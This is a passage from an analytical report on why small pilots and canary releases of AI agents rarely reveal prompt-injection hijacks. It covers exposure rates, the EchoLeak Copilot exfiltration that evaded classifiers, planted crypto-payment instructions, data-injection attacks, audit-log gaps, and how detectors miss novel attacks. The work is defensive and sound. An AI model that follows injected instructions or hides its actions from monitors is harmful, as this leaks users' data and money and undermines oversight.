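The clean pilot still provides some evidence. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in 36 injections puts the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate at about $3/36$, or 8%, so the pilot would almost certainly have caught an agent that obeyed half of the injections it met. But this calculation treats the 36 injected pages as independent attacks, when the pages are not independent and most are not attacks.

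### Few hosts, and few real attacks

In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, the largest group of injections was meant to spoil the output of bots that copy the site by making them produce garbage, such as a list of random numbers. Others were meant to forbid the reuse of personal information or reveal automated visitors. Only 157 of the 15,387 injections were meant to make the AI system run a damaging command, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. These last two kinds appeared on at most 151 of 11,722 pages.

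If the pages in the pilot have the same mix, the expected number with a command or data-theft injection falls from 36 to about 0.47. The chance of encountering none is then about 63%, so even an agent that obeyed every such instruction would probably complete the pilot without a failure of this kind. Many of these instructions also require access that the agent may not have. For example, an instruction to delete a database table does nothing to a user whose agent has no database.

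A pilot would expose an agent that obeys the garbage requests, because a user who asks for a summary and gets random numbers will probably complain. But 99% of the injections in the collection tell the system to drop its current task and do something else. A model can learn to ignore such direct commands and still act on an email that makes a forbidden action look authorised.

Injected pages cluster on the same sites, which weakens the pilot further. The 9,676 pages average 34 per host. In the extreme case where an agent that reaches an affected site reads 34 injected pages there, the expected 36 pages would come from about one site, and the pilot would have roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering no injections. Extending the pilot would help less than expected because old injections tend to stay in place, so it would partly encounter the same texts again. Of the affected pages that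 the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

Injections are rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. People spend much of their time on popular sites, so a pilot's users may meet fewer injections than a random draw from the crawl would suggest. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were also in HTTP headers, which an agent that works from the visible page never reads.

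Other biases make the count too low. Common Crawl omits most social media and anything behind a login. The search by Khodayari and colleagues relied on known English phrases, so it could miss disguised wording, other languages and text inside images. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give the crawler a harmless page. The team therefore presents its count as a lower bound.

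Attackers can also raise the exposure rate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. The attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. One page imitated the documentation of a programming library and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. The rate of one injected page in 124,000 was irrelevant to a developer whose agent looked up that library. In a pilot whose users don't write code, the agents might never have encountered the page.

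### Email and downloadable skills

Web crawls can't measure how often agents encounter attacks in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Defender software caught almost 10,000 injection attempts in four weeks. Converting this count of messages to an exposure rate requires the number of messages that Defender scanned. The count also leaves out any attempts that Defender missed.

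Even a sudden jump in such counts does not always mean that attacks on models have increased. Microsoft built a detector for text hidden in invisible characters, a known way to hide instructions to a model. Its detections rose from about 21,000 messages on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) explains that phishers were using this technique to get ordinary scams past email filters.

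The highest measured rates come from marketplaces for agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. The table compares these rates with the web counts.

| What researchers counted | Count | Out of | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with an explicit injection | 9,676 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 124,000 | *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* |
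| Sites with an injection attempt in llms.txt | 2 | 113,457 | 1 in 57,000 | Andrews |
| Skills confirmed as malicious | 157 | 98,380 | 1 in 630 | *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) |
| Skills judged malicious or suspicious | 338 | About 6,300 | 1 in 19 | *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) |

The two rates for skills differ by a factor of more than thirty, partly because the researchers used different collections and definitions. If only the 206 skills judged malicious count, the last rate falls to about one in 30. Much of this material is ordinary malware distributed as skills. Even so, if 1,000 pilot users each installed five skills at random, the lower rate would imply about eight malicious installations, so a pilot of an agent that installs skills could test it against real attacks.

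Whether a limited release encounters an attack depends on timing. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign in a skills marketplace called ClawHub that researchers disclosed on February 1, 2026. By February 5 they had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. A pilot that finished before the campaign would have encountered none of these skills, so its clean result would have been little help in predicting the result of a pilot held during the campaign. More such campaigns may follow, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack.

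### A canary cancels what both versions share

A canary has a further problem, because engineers judge it by comparing the new version with the old. If each version handles $n$ sessions at the same exposure rate $e$, the expected difference in hijacks is

$$n \times e \times (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}),$$

where the two $s$ terms are the versions' attack success rates. If both versions fall for the same attacks, the difference is zero, whether the shared success rate is 1% or 80%.

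The old and new versions of an agent are likely to share weaknesses, because most updates change a menu, a tool or a few lines of the developer's instructions and keep the same underlying model. Even when an update replaces the model, the product usually still mixes instructions and third-party text in one stream. Comparing the two versions shows whether the update made the agent worse, but a company could ship a hundred updates that each pass this comparison and still have an agent that was vulnerable from the start.

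Netflix's canary tests show how well these comparisons can detect regressions. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) aimed to stop a bad release within seconds. Standard statistical tests control the risk of a false alarm only if engineers run them once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Netflix's engineers kept checking early, which raised that risk with every extra check. The team replaced the standard tests with sequential tests, which keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often engineers check.

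The method draws a band around each version's measured distribution, such as the share of videos that start within any given time. After $n$ observations, the band extends above and below the measured curve by

$$\varepsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+\ln n) + 0.8\ln(1612/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the maximum chance that the true curve ever leaves the band. As soon as the bands for the two versions fail to overlap at some point, the test declares a difference.

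In one Netflix canary, the new version made videos slower to start. The test detected this after about 65 seconds, although the median delay had grown by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the shortfall in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have taken at least 30 minutes.

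Both faults affected many ordinary users, and every press of the play button supplied another observation, whereas hijacks supply very few. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the band extends about 9 percentage points each way after 1,000 observations and 0.3 points after a million. In the pilot example, a hijack happens on about one page in twelve million, far too rarely to shift a curve visibly.

Another of the team's tests compares the time between events, which better suits errors that either happen or don't. But Lindon and colleagues note that judging takes longer when events arrive slowly, and usage patterns may change in the meantime. They suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead, which removes swings that affect both versions. Lindon and Malek developed sequential tests for such counts. This design is right for ordinary swings in traffic, such as a busy Saturday evening, but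 it also cancels out a wave of attacks that succeeds equally often against both versions.

The obvious fix is to stop the release after any confirmed hijack. This rule doesn't depend on the old version, but it can only trigger if attacks occur during the canary. If the product reads 500 million pages a day, a one-day canary with 1% of the traffic covers 5 million pages. Under the earlier assumptions, it should produce about 0.4 hijacks on average, so about two in three such canaries would have none.

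### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three uses only whether each trial produced the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to learn more from the same sample by using each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the behaviour on any one run. Two queries that have not yet produced the behaviour may have probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion. If the highest probabilities rise quickly as the sample grows, the behaviour is likely to appear at a larger scale.

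The method works in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the population that the model will face.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, either by running the query many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the relation between these scores and the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

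The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

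Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution. The forecasts also did well in smaller tests of whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers.

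This answers the claim that small samples can't reveal rare failures, but it covers only growth in the number of queries and assumes that they keep coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They did not study shifts in the kind of query, and they warn that adversaries may adapt to the model. They add that beta test data can correct for part of a mismatch between test and deployment, but not for changes over time.

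One of their experiments suggests that it matters who writes the queries. They had two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, write queries meant to elicit the same harmful output, and forecast which would find the riskiest query on a fixed budget. They fitted a separate line for each writer. In the case they illustrate, Sonnet's queries were riskier and their risk rose faster as the number of queries grew, so a line fitted to Haiku's queries would have been wrong for Sonnet's. Even with a separate line for each, the forecast picked the better writer in only 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

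People who attack agents can change their writing much more than that, as the jump from 11% to 81% in NIST's tests showed. A line fitted to the old attacks predicts only what more attacks of the same kind would achieve. A pilot is an even weaker basis for prediction, because nearly all its inputs are ordinary pages and messages, and the ten riskiest of these may not resemble anything an attacker would write.

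Jones and colleagues also consider searching for failures directly, but object that a search can find cases too rare to occur in practice. This objection is fair for accidental failures, but much weaker when an attacker can run the same search and send the agent the inputs it finds.

The method can still help a company that runs a pilot. If the company can identify the few injected pages that its agent encountered, it can replay each one hundreds of times and measure how close the agent came to obeying. For 36 injections, this gives far more information than 36 yes-or-no results. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast during deployment, which would make it less sensitive to shifts in what users send. But the pages would still represent only the attacks in circulation at the time, which can be very similar to one another. *MalSkillBench* (2026) is a test set of 703 malicious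 skills found in the wild plus generated examples. In 86% of the wild skills, the attacker used the same trick, a harmless-looking task that first requires the user or agent to install a fake component. A forecast fitted to the wild skills alone would mostly measure resistance to that trick.

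## What monitoring records when an agent is hijacked

A successful attack during a limited release serves as a warning only if someone recognises the hijack. The probability that someone does is $p_{\text{notice}}$, the last factor in $d$. It depends heavily on telemetry, the data a product sends back to its maker about how it is running and how people use it.

Suppose a planted message makes the email assistant forward a private document to a stranger before it finishes the summary and draft replies its user asked for. The table compares what monitoring records during this hijack with what it records for the faulty web service in Google's canary example.

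| Signal | Faulty web service | Hijacked assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Rises to 20% | Unchanged, because the mail server accepts the message |
| Delay | Often changes | Perhaps a second longer, for one extra tool call |
| Task completion | Falls | Unchanged, because the user gets the summary and drafts |
| User ratings | Fall | Unchanged, unless the user finds the forwarded message |
| Tool calls | Not applicable | One more than the task required |
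| Action log | Failed requests | One more sent email, with the recipient's address |

The number of tool calls and the action log change only slightly. If the assistants in a pilot send a total of 5,000 emails a day, one email containing the stolen document adds 0.02% to that day's total. The mail server would normally accept the message, because the assistant used the user's valid login and had permission to send email.

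The recipient's address is the best clue to a hijacking, though people often write to new addresses for good reasons. Without the address, even a complete list of operations may not help. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that used only the sequence of operations to identify thefts in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory. The test included 4,360 harmless sessions in which agents had to recall something from memory and email a status update to a team. The detector flagged any session in which an agent consulted its memory before sending a message, which is necessary both for a theft through memory and for an ordinary reminder about a deadline.

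Some products add a human observer by asking the user to approve an action first, but the user usually has to judge the action from what the agent displays. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacked several commercial agents with text that the agents mistook for trustworthy data, such as the name of a comment's author. One browser agent asked the user to confirm a click without saying what it would click. Coding agents explained their reasoning, but because they had accepted the false data, a malicious command looked like a fix from the project's own maintainer. Choi and colleagues expect that users would probably approve it.

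### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's email and files. Its EchoLeak flaw meant that an attacker could cause harm outside the product with an email the user never had to see. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email could sit unopened in an inbox until the user asked Copilot about a subject it mentioned, such as leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved the email as relevant material and followed its instructions.

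According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user's application automatically requested outside content while displaying Copilot's answer. That request carried the stolen data to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the application already trusted. In Copilot's ordinary metrics, this looked like a user asking a question and receiving an answer. The theft was complete when the data reached the attacker's server, where Microsoft collects no telemetry.

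The user would have had little to report. In the email, the attacker told Copilot not to mention it, and the only visible sign was something like a broken image. A user could have rated the answer highly. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment an aim of their hijacking competition because users tend to see only an agent's final response.

Microsoft also had safeguards against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, and a filter removed outside links from answers. Reddy and Gujral report that the attack passed both, partly because the attacker worded the email as a request to its human recipient.

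Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the product had far more users than a typical pilot when researchers deliberately looking for a weakness found this one. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. That may well be true, and after Aim Security's report Microsoft knew what traces to look for. Before the report, a lack of alarms was weak evidence that nobody had exploited the flaw, because the attack was designed to avoid setting them off.

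### Missing and incomplete logs

An investigator who suspects a hijack needs to know what the agent read and what it did next. Microsoft 365 keeps an audit log that should record each file Copilot opens for a user. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the gap depended on how the user asked for the summary and could appear by chance.

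Another researcher had reported the flaw about a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025, after Korman's report, and told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Heise's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft had known of the flaw for months and had not told its customers or the public. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no specific case of harm. But harm would have been harder to trace than usual, because the flaw removed the evidence investigators would look for first.

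Korman mainly worried about a dishonest employee copying files before leaving, and the published account does not involve hidden instructions. The gap still matters for hijacks because a company that compares the files an agent opened with the files its task required would miss any improper access that was not logged.

Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found a different gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August and September 2025, the audit log missed four kinds of change to an agent's settings. Someone with permission to edit an agent could open it to anonymous users and switch off the recording of its conversations, and the log would show neither change. Microsoft's log of Copilot interactions covers only signed-in users, so the anonymous conversations would be missing from that log too. Microsoft fixed the problem by October.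 In November, Datadog found that the audit log was again missing two of the four kinds of change at least some of the time, and this was still the case in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

A vendor may promise business customers that it will not keep or read their conversations, which protects them from leaks and curious staff. The vendor may then have a count of emails sent but no copy of the message that caused one of them. Ordinary storage limits can also remove records. Korman could not provide a screenshot of a case in which the audit gap had appeared by chance, because Copilot had shortened the old chat.

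### When almost every alarm is false

Ordinary metrics barely register a hijack, so companies also run detectors designed to catch hijacks. Some examine the text an agent is about to read, and others the action it is about to take. A detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. When attacks are rare, precision can be very low even if recall is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

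Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for computer networks in 2000. The example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records, so the probability that a given record belongs to an intrusion is $P(I) = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. If $A$ stands for an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the precision:

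$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(A \mid \text{not } I)}.$$

If the detector flags every intrusion and one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it instead flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% are. The share of intrusions it catches matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson thought that operators would soon ignore a system that was usually wrong, citing research on control rooms in power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

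The same calculation applies to the pilot of 4.5 million pages, about 36 of which contain an injection. Give the company a detector with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is better than most published results:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{36 \times 0.99}{36 \times 0.99 + 4{,}499{,}964 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{36}{36 + 4{,}500} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The detector produces about 4,500 false alarms, or around 125 for every real injection. Only about 0.47 of the expected 36 injections would try to run a damaging command or steal data, so about one alarm in 10,000 would be for such an attack.

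A company can investigate alarms more thoroughly during a pilot than after general release, because a pilot produces fewer of them. Over 90 days, 4,500 false alarms come to 50 a day, which one reviewer could check in about four hours at five minutes each. If agents read 500 million pages a day after general release, the same detector will produce 500,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to check. But even during the pilot, the reviewer has to stay alert through thousands of harmless pages and recognise an attack that may resemble an ordinary request.

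Axelsson also considered what the absence of an alarm means. In the pilot, 99.9992% of pages contain no injection. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about that same percentage of the pages it let through, but only because attacks are so rare.

### Detectors at strict thresholds

Most detectors give each item a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in a pilot.

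*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when 2% of sessions contained attacks. At one attack per 1,000 sessions, the implied share was 0.4%. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were difficult to classify.

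On the web, the difficult cases include pages about prompt injection. Google's early experiments in searching Common Crawl for prompt injections turned up mostly research papers, educational posts and security articles. An agent that researches computer security for its user would encounter many such pages.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated how precision falls as attacks become rarer. For the better of its two main detectors, 89% of alarms were correct when there were nine harmless items for every injection, but only 7% were correct when there were 999. The pilot has about 125,000 harmless pages per injection, and at that ratio about one in 1,700 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

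*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore compares detectors by the share of attacks they catch when they flag only 1% of harmless tool outputs. It acknowledges that it set each threshold using the same harmless examples it used to test the detector, an advantage a deployed product would not have. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 45,000 false alarms in the pilot.

Long documents cause a further problem. Many detectors divide a document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each of $N$ windows has an independent false-alarm probability $p$, the probability of a false alarm on the document is

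$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. A 1% false-alarm rate per window becomes a 98% rate for the whole document. A developer can correct this by making the threshold stricter for longer documents. To keep this document's rate at 1%, each window's rate must be about one in 40,000. The paper's detector still ranked attacks above harmless documents almost perfectly at this length, so the high false-alarm rate came from the threshold rather than from an inability to tell the two apart.

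### Attacks the detector has not learned

Detectors held to a low false-alarm rate catch far fewer attacks when the attacks are unfamiliar. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on one collection of attacks and harmless prompts and tested them on others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one of the strongest detectors caught 74% of attacks from the familiar collection, but 34%, 35% and 10% of attacks from three unfamiliar ones.

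The 74% figure is rough, because the familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. The unfamiliar collections were larger, but one contained harmful requests typed by a user, which are a different problem from instructions hidden in a web page. The drop still matters for a pilot, because attackers can read about known attacks and write different ones.

Choi and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that NIST had also used. They ran 935 familiar injections, which tell the agent to do something other than its task, and 108 attacks of the kind they had introduced, in which planted text passes for trustworthy data. A widely available guardrail that screens incoming text flagged 326 (35%) of the familiar injections and none of the new attacks.

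A second guardrail checked whether the agent's proposed actions fitted the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 new attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the planted data as the reason in only one of those 14, so the reviewer would have started with a misleading explanation in the other 13. The check fails because the agent is still doing the user's task. If the user asks the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, and the agent mistakes the attacker's command for the maintainer's, running the command fits the request.

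Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar weakness with email. They wrote pairs of messages that differed in one clause, which in only one version asserted that the user's assistant already had authority to act. Two versions of a standard injection classifier had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the messages apart, close to chance. The test was hard because the classifier read only the email, and, as with the travel refund, the wording alone is not enough to tell whether such an assertion is true.

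"We observed no attacks" can therefore mean either that no attacks arrived or that those that did were unlike the ones developers trained the detector on. Retesting the detector on known attacks can't show which is true.

The detector can also miss the same injections that hijack the agent. The developers of both learn from the same published attacks, so the injections that a detector recognises are often those that the agent already resists. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the agent without added guardrails followed 0.2% of the familiar injections and 49% of the new attacks. Suppose a pilot contains 900 familiar injections and 100 new attacks, with the same success rates, and the first guardrail records what it flags without blocking it. It will flag about 31% of all the attacks but only about 1% of the roughly 51 hijacks, 49 of which come from the new attacks. Because $p_{\text{notice}}$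 concerns hijacks, the 31% would be a badly misleading estimate of it.

Training a model to resist injections may also make it report fewer of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 emails with injections written by people to an ordinary Llama model and to a version trained to resist such attacks. They asked both to summarise the emails and warn the user of anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections by sending an email, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of them and the trained version flagged 54.6%. If a company put the trained version in a canary and counted these warnings, it would see fewer reported attacks than with the ordinary model, even if the same number had arrived.

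### How long zero-day attacks went unnoticed

In conventional software, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that is not yet public, so antivirus programs usually have no signature for it. Bilge and Dumitras's *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) summarises their 2012 study of data from 11 million computers running products from the security company Symantec.

The researchers started with flaws that had since become public and identified the malicious files that exploited them. They then searched Symantec's stored download records for earlier copies of those files. If a copy had reached a computer before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

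They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Their small reach helps explain why attacks went unnoticed, but the Conficker worm also went undetected while it infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months.

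We cannot tell from these figures how long an attack on an AI agent would last. The study covered only Windows software, customers who had agreed to share data, and flaws that eventually became public. It also missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including many used through web pages or in targeted attacks. Bilge and Dumitras describe their durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the records began. But the study shows that attacks on computers already running security software can continue for much longer than a 90-day pilot.

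It also shows the value of old records. Symantec had kept information about files that nobody considered suspicious when users downloaded them, and the researchers could search it once they knew what to look for. Searching for an old prompt injection would be harder because an attacker can reword the hidden instruction for every victim, whereas exact copies of a malicious file share the same digital fingerprint.

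### What checks inside the product add

A company can judge its agent by more than error codes. Agents now come with checks on web content and proposed actions, which produce signals that an ordinary canary lacks, such as flagged pages, blocked actions and approval requests that users refuse. If an attacker sends the same text to thousands of people, even a detector with modest recall can reveal the campaign, because the company can start searching for the other copies once it catches one. The ordinary Llama model's 89.8% also shows that an agent can be good at spotting familiar attacks when its developers ask it to report them.

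Checks on actions can help against unfamiliar attacks if they enforce fixed rules instead of judging whether an action seems reasonable. For example, a rule might require approval before an agent sends a file to an address the user has never written to. This rule applies no matter how the attacker words the email. Choi and colleagues tested a system that limits which tools an agent may call and what details it may pass to them. The system reduced the success rate of their new attacks from 49% to 22%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%.

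A stricter system, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it, stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. A company could keep the agent useful by recording what the stricter rules would have blocked without stopping anything. Most of the records would be false alarms, though, since the rules interfered with more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise do.

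These checks add less to $p_{\text{notice}}$ the more hijacks they miss, and counting alarms does not measure how many they miss. Planting known attacks measures recall for those attacks. To look for others, reviewers could read the full records of sessions that raised no alarm. A random sample of these would be almost useless, because the pilot's expected rate was one hijack per twelve million pages. Reviewers would do better to focus on sessions in which the agent read outside text and then sent data to a new recipient, spent money or ran code.

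A company with two detectors can also borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one detector finds 20 real attacks, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the detectors work independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The two detectors have found 25 different attacks between them, so they have probably missed about five. But if the developers trained both on the same known attacks, the detectors will tend to find and miss the same ones, and the estimate of missed attacks will be too low. The method works better when the detectors use different evidence, such as when one is a classifier that reads incoming text and the other is a rule that looks only at recipients.

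Finally, a company can search its old records whenever researchers describe a new kind of attack, as Bilge and Dumitras did. This could reveal attacks in a pilot that seemed free of them, but only if the company had kept the text its agents read. A company that deleted records after 30 days and learned of an attack after 312 days would have no pilot records left to search.

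## Why attackers may hold back until general release

Searching old records can only uncover attacks that took place, and a pilot may also be quiet because nobody attacked it. Some attackers save a working attack until the product has more users. Some ignore a product with only 1,000 users. Others would attack the pilot but have not yet learned how the product works.

Attacks may be absent from a pilot even if no attacker is deliberately waiting. Someone who plants instructions on a web page for any agent that visits may never have heard of the pilot. If one web user in 100,000 visits that page in a given month, the expected number of visitors from a 1,000-user pilot is 0.01. After a general release to 10 million people, it is 100. The attacks would seem to start with the general release, although the attacker had changed nothing.

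The vendor sees the same absence of attacks in all three cases, but different things would end it.

| Why nobody attacks | What ends the quiet | Does a longer pilot help? | Does a larger pilot help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are waiting | The general release | Only if they fear losing the attack in the meantime | Yes, if it becomes worth the risk of exposing the attack |
| Attackers ignore a small target | More users | A little | Yes |
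| Attackers are still learning | Time and practice | Yes | Somewhat, because more attackers can get access |

### When it pays to wait

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the decision to wait. Their attacker, typically a government, has a way into a target's computers and has to choose when to use it. Using it now may give it away, but if the attacker waits too long, someone else may find the weakness and fix it. The model has four main quantities:

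- Stealth, $S$, is the probability that the weakness will still be usable in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, $P$, is the same probability if the attacker does not use it now.
- The discount, $w$, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. A typical value for a period of a year is 0.9.
- The stakes are what the attacker would gain by striking now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how likely other values are in future, but not when they will occur.

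Stealth in this sense is about survival. If a target notices an intrusion but never fixes the hole, $S$ stays high.

The attacker's policy is a threshold $T$: strike whenever the stakes are at least $T$. Let $q$ be the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and $G$ the average gain when they do. The value $V$ of having the attack is then

$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV.$$

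The first term covers periods in which the attacker strikes, collects $G$ and keeps the attack with probability $S$. The second covers periods in which the attacker holds back and keeps it with probability $P$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + q\,w(P-S)}.$$

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and $w$ is 0.9. The best threshold depends on the other two quantities:

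| Persistence | Stealth | Best policy | Value of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Strike whatever the stakes | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Wait for a 3 or higher | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Wait for a 4 or higher | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Strike whatever the stakes | 12.50 |

In the last row, using the attack does not make it more likely to disappear, so the attacker has no reason to save it. Waiting is also more attractive when large stakes are rare. If the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the best policy is to wait for an 8, the fourth-lowest value instead of the third-lowest. Low stealth, high persistence and rare large stakes all favour waiting. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

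Axelrod and Iliev's four case studies support this warning less well than the mathematics does, because none shows an attacker waiting successfully. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, apparently used it as soon as they could. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was hasty, and Chinese military espionage, which China denies, was routine. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the fourth, its halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan, for something more important. Examples of successful waiting are hard to find because an attacker who is still waiting has not yet done anything that can be studied.

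### The pilot and the general release as two periods

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker can't predict when the stakes will rise. In a product release, however, attackers can get a good idea of the timing from the vendor's announcements. The two-period version below adapts their model to this case and does not appear in their paper.

Suppose an attacker has one working injection. It would gain $A$ during the pilot and $B$ after the general release. An attacker who strikes in the pilot gets $A$ and can strike again later if the injection survives, for an expected total of $A + wSB$. An attacker who waits gets $wPB$. Striking in the pilot pays only if

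$$A > w(P - S)B.$$

The difference $P - S$ is the amount by which using the injection reduces its chance of still working at the general release.

Suppose a mass attacker makes one dollar per user, with 1,000 users in the pilot and 10 million after it. Let $w$ be 0.95, $P$ be 0.5 and $S$ be 0.4, so that using the injection adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing it. The right-hand side is then $950,000, while the attacker would make $1,000 from the pilot. Attacking during the pilot would make sense only if it reduced the injection's chance of survival by less than about one in 9,500.

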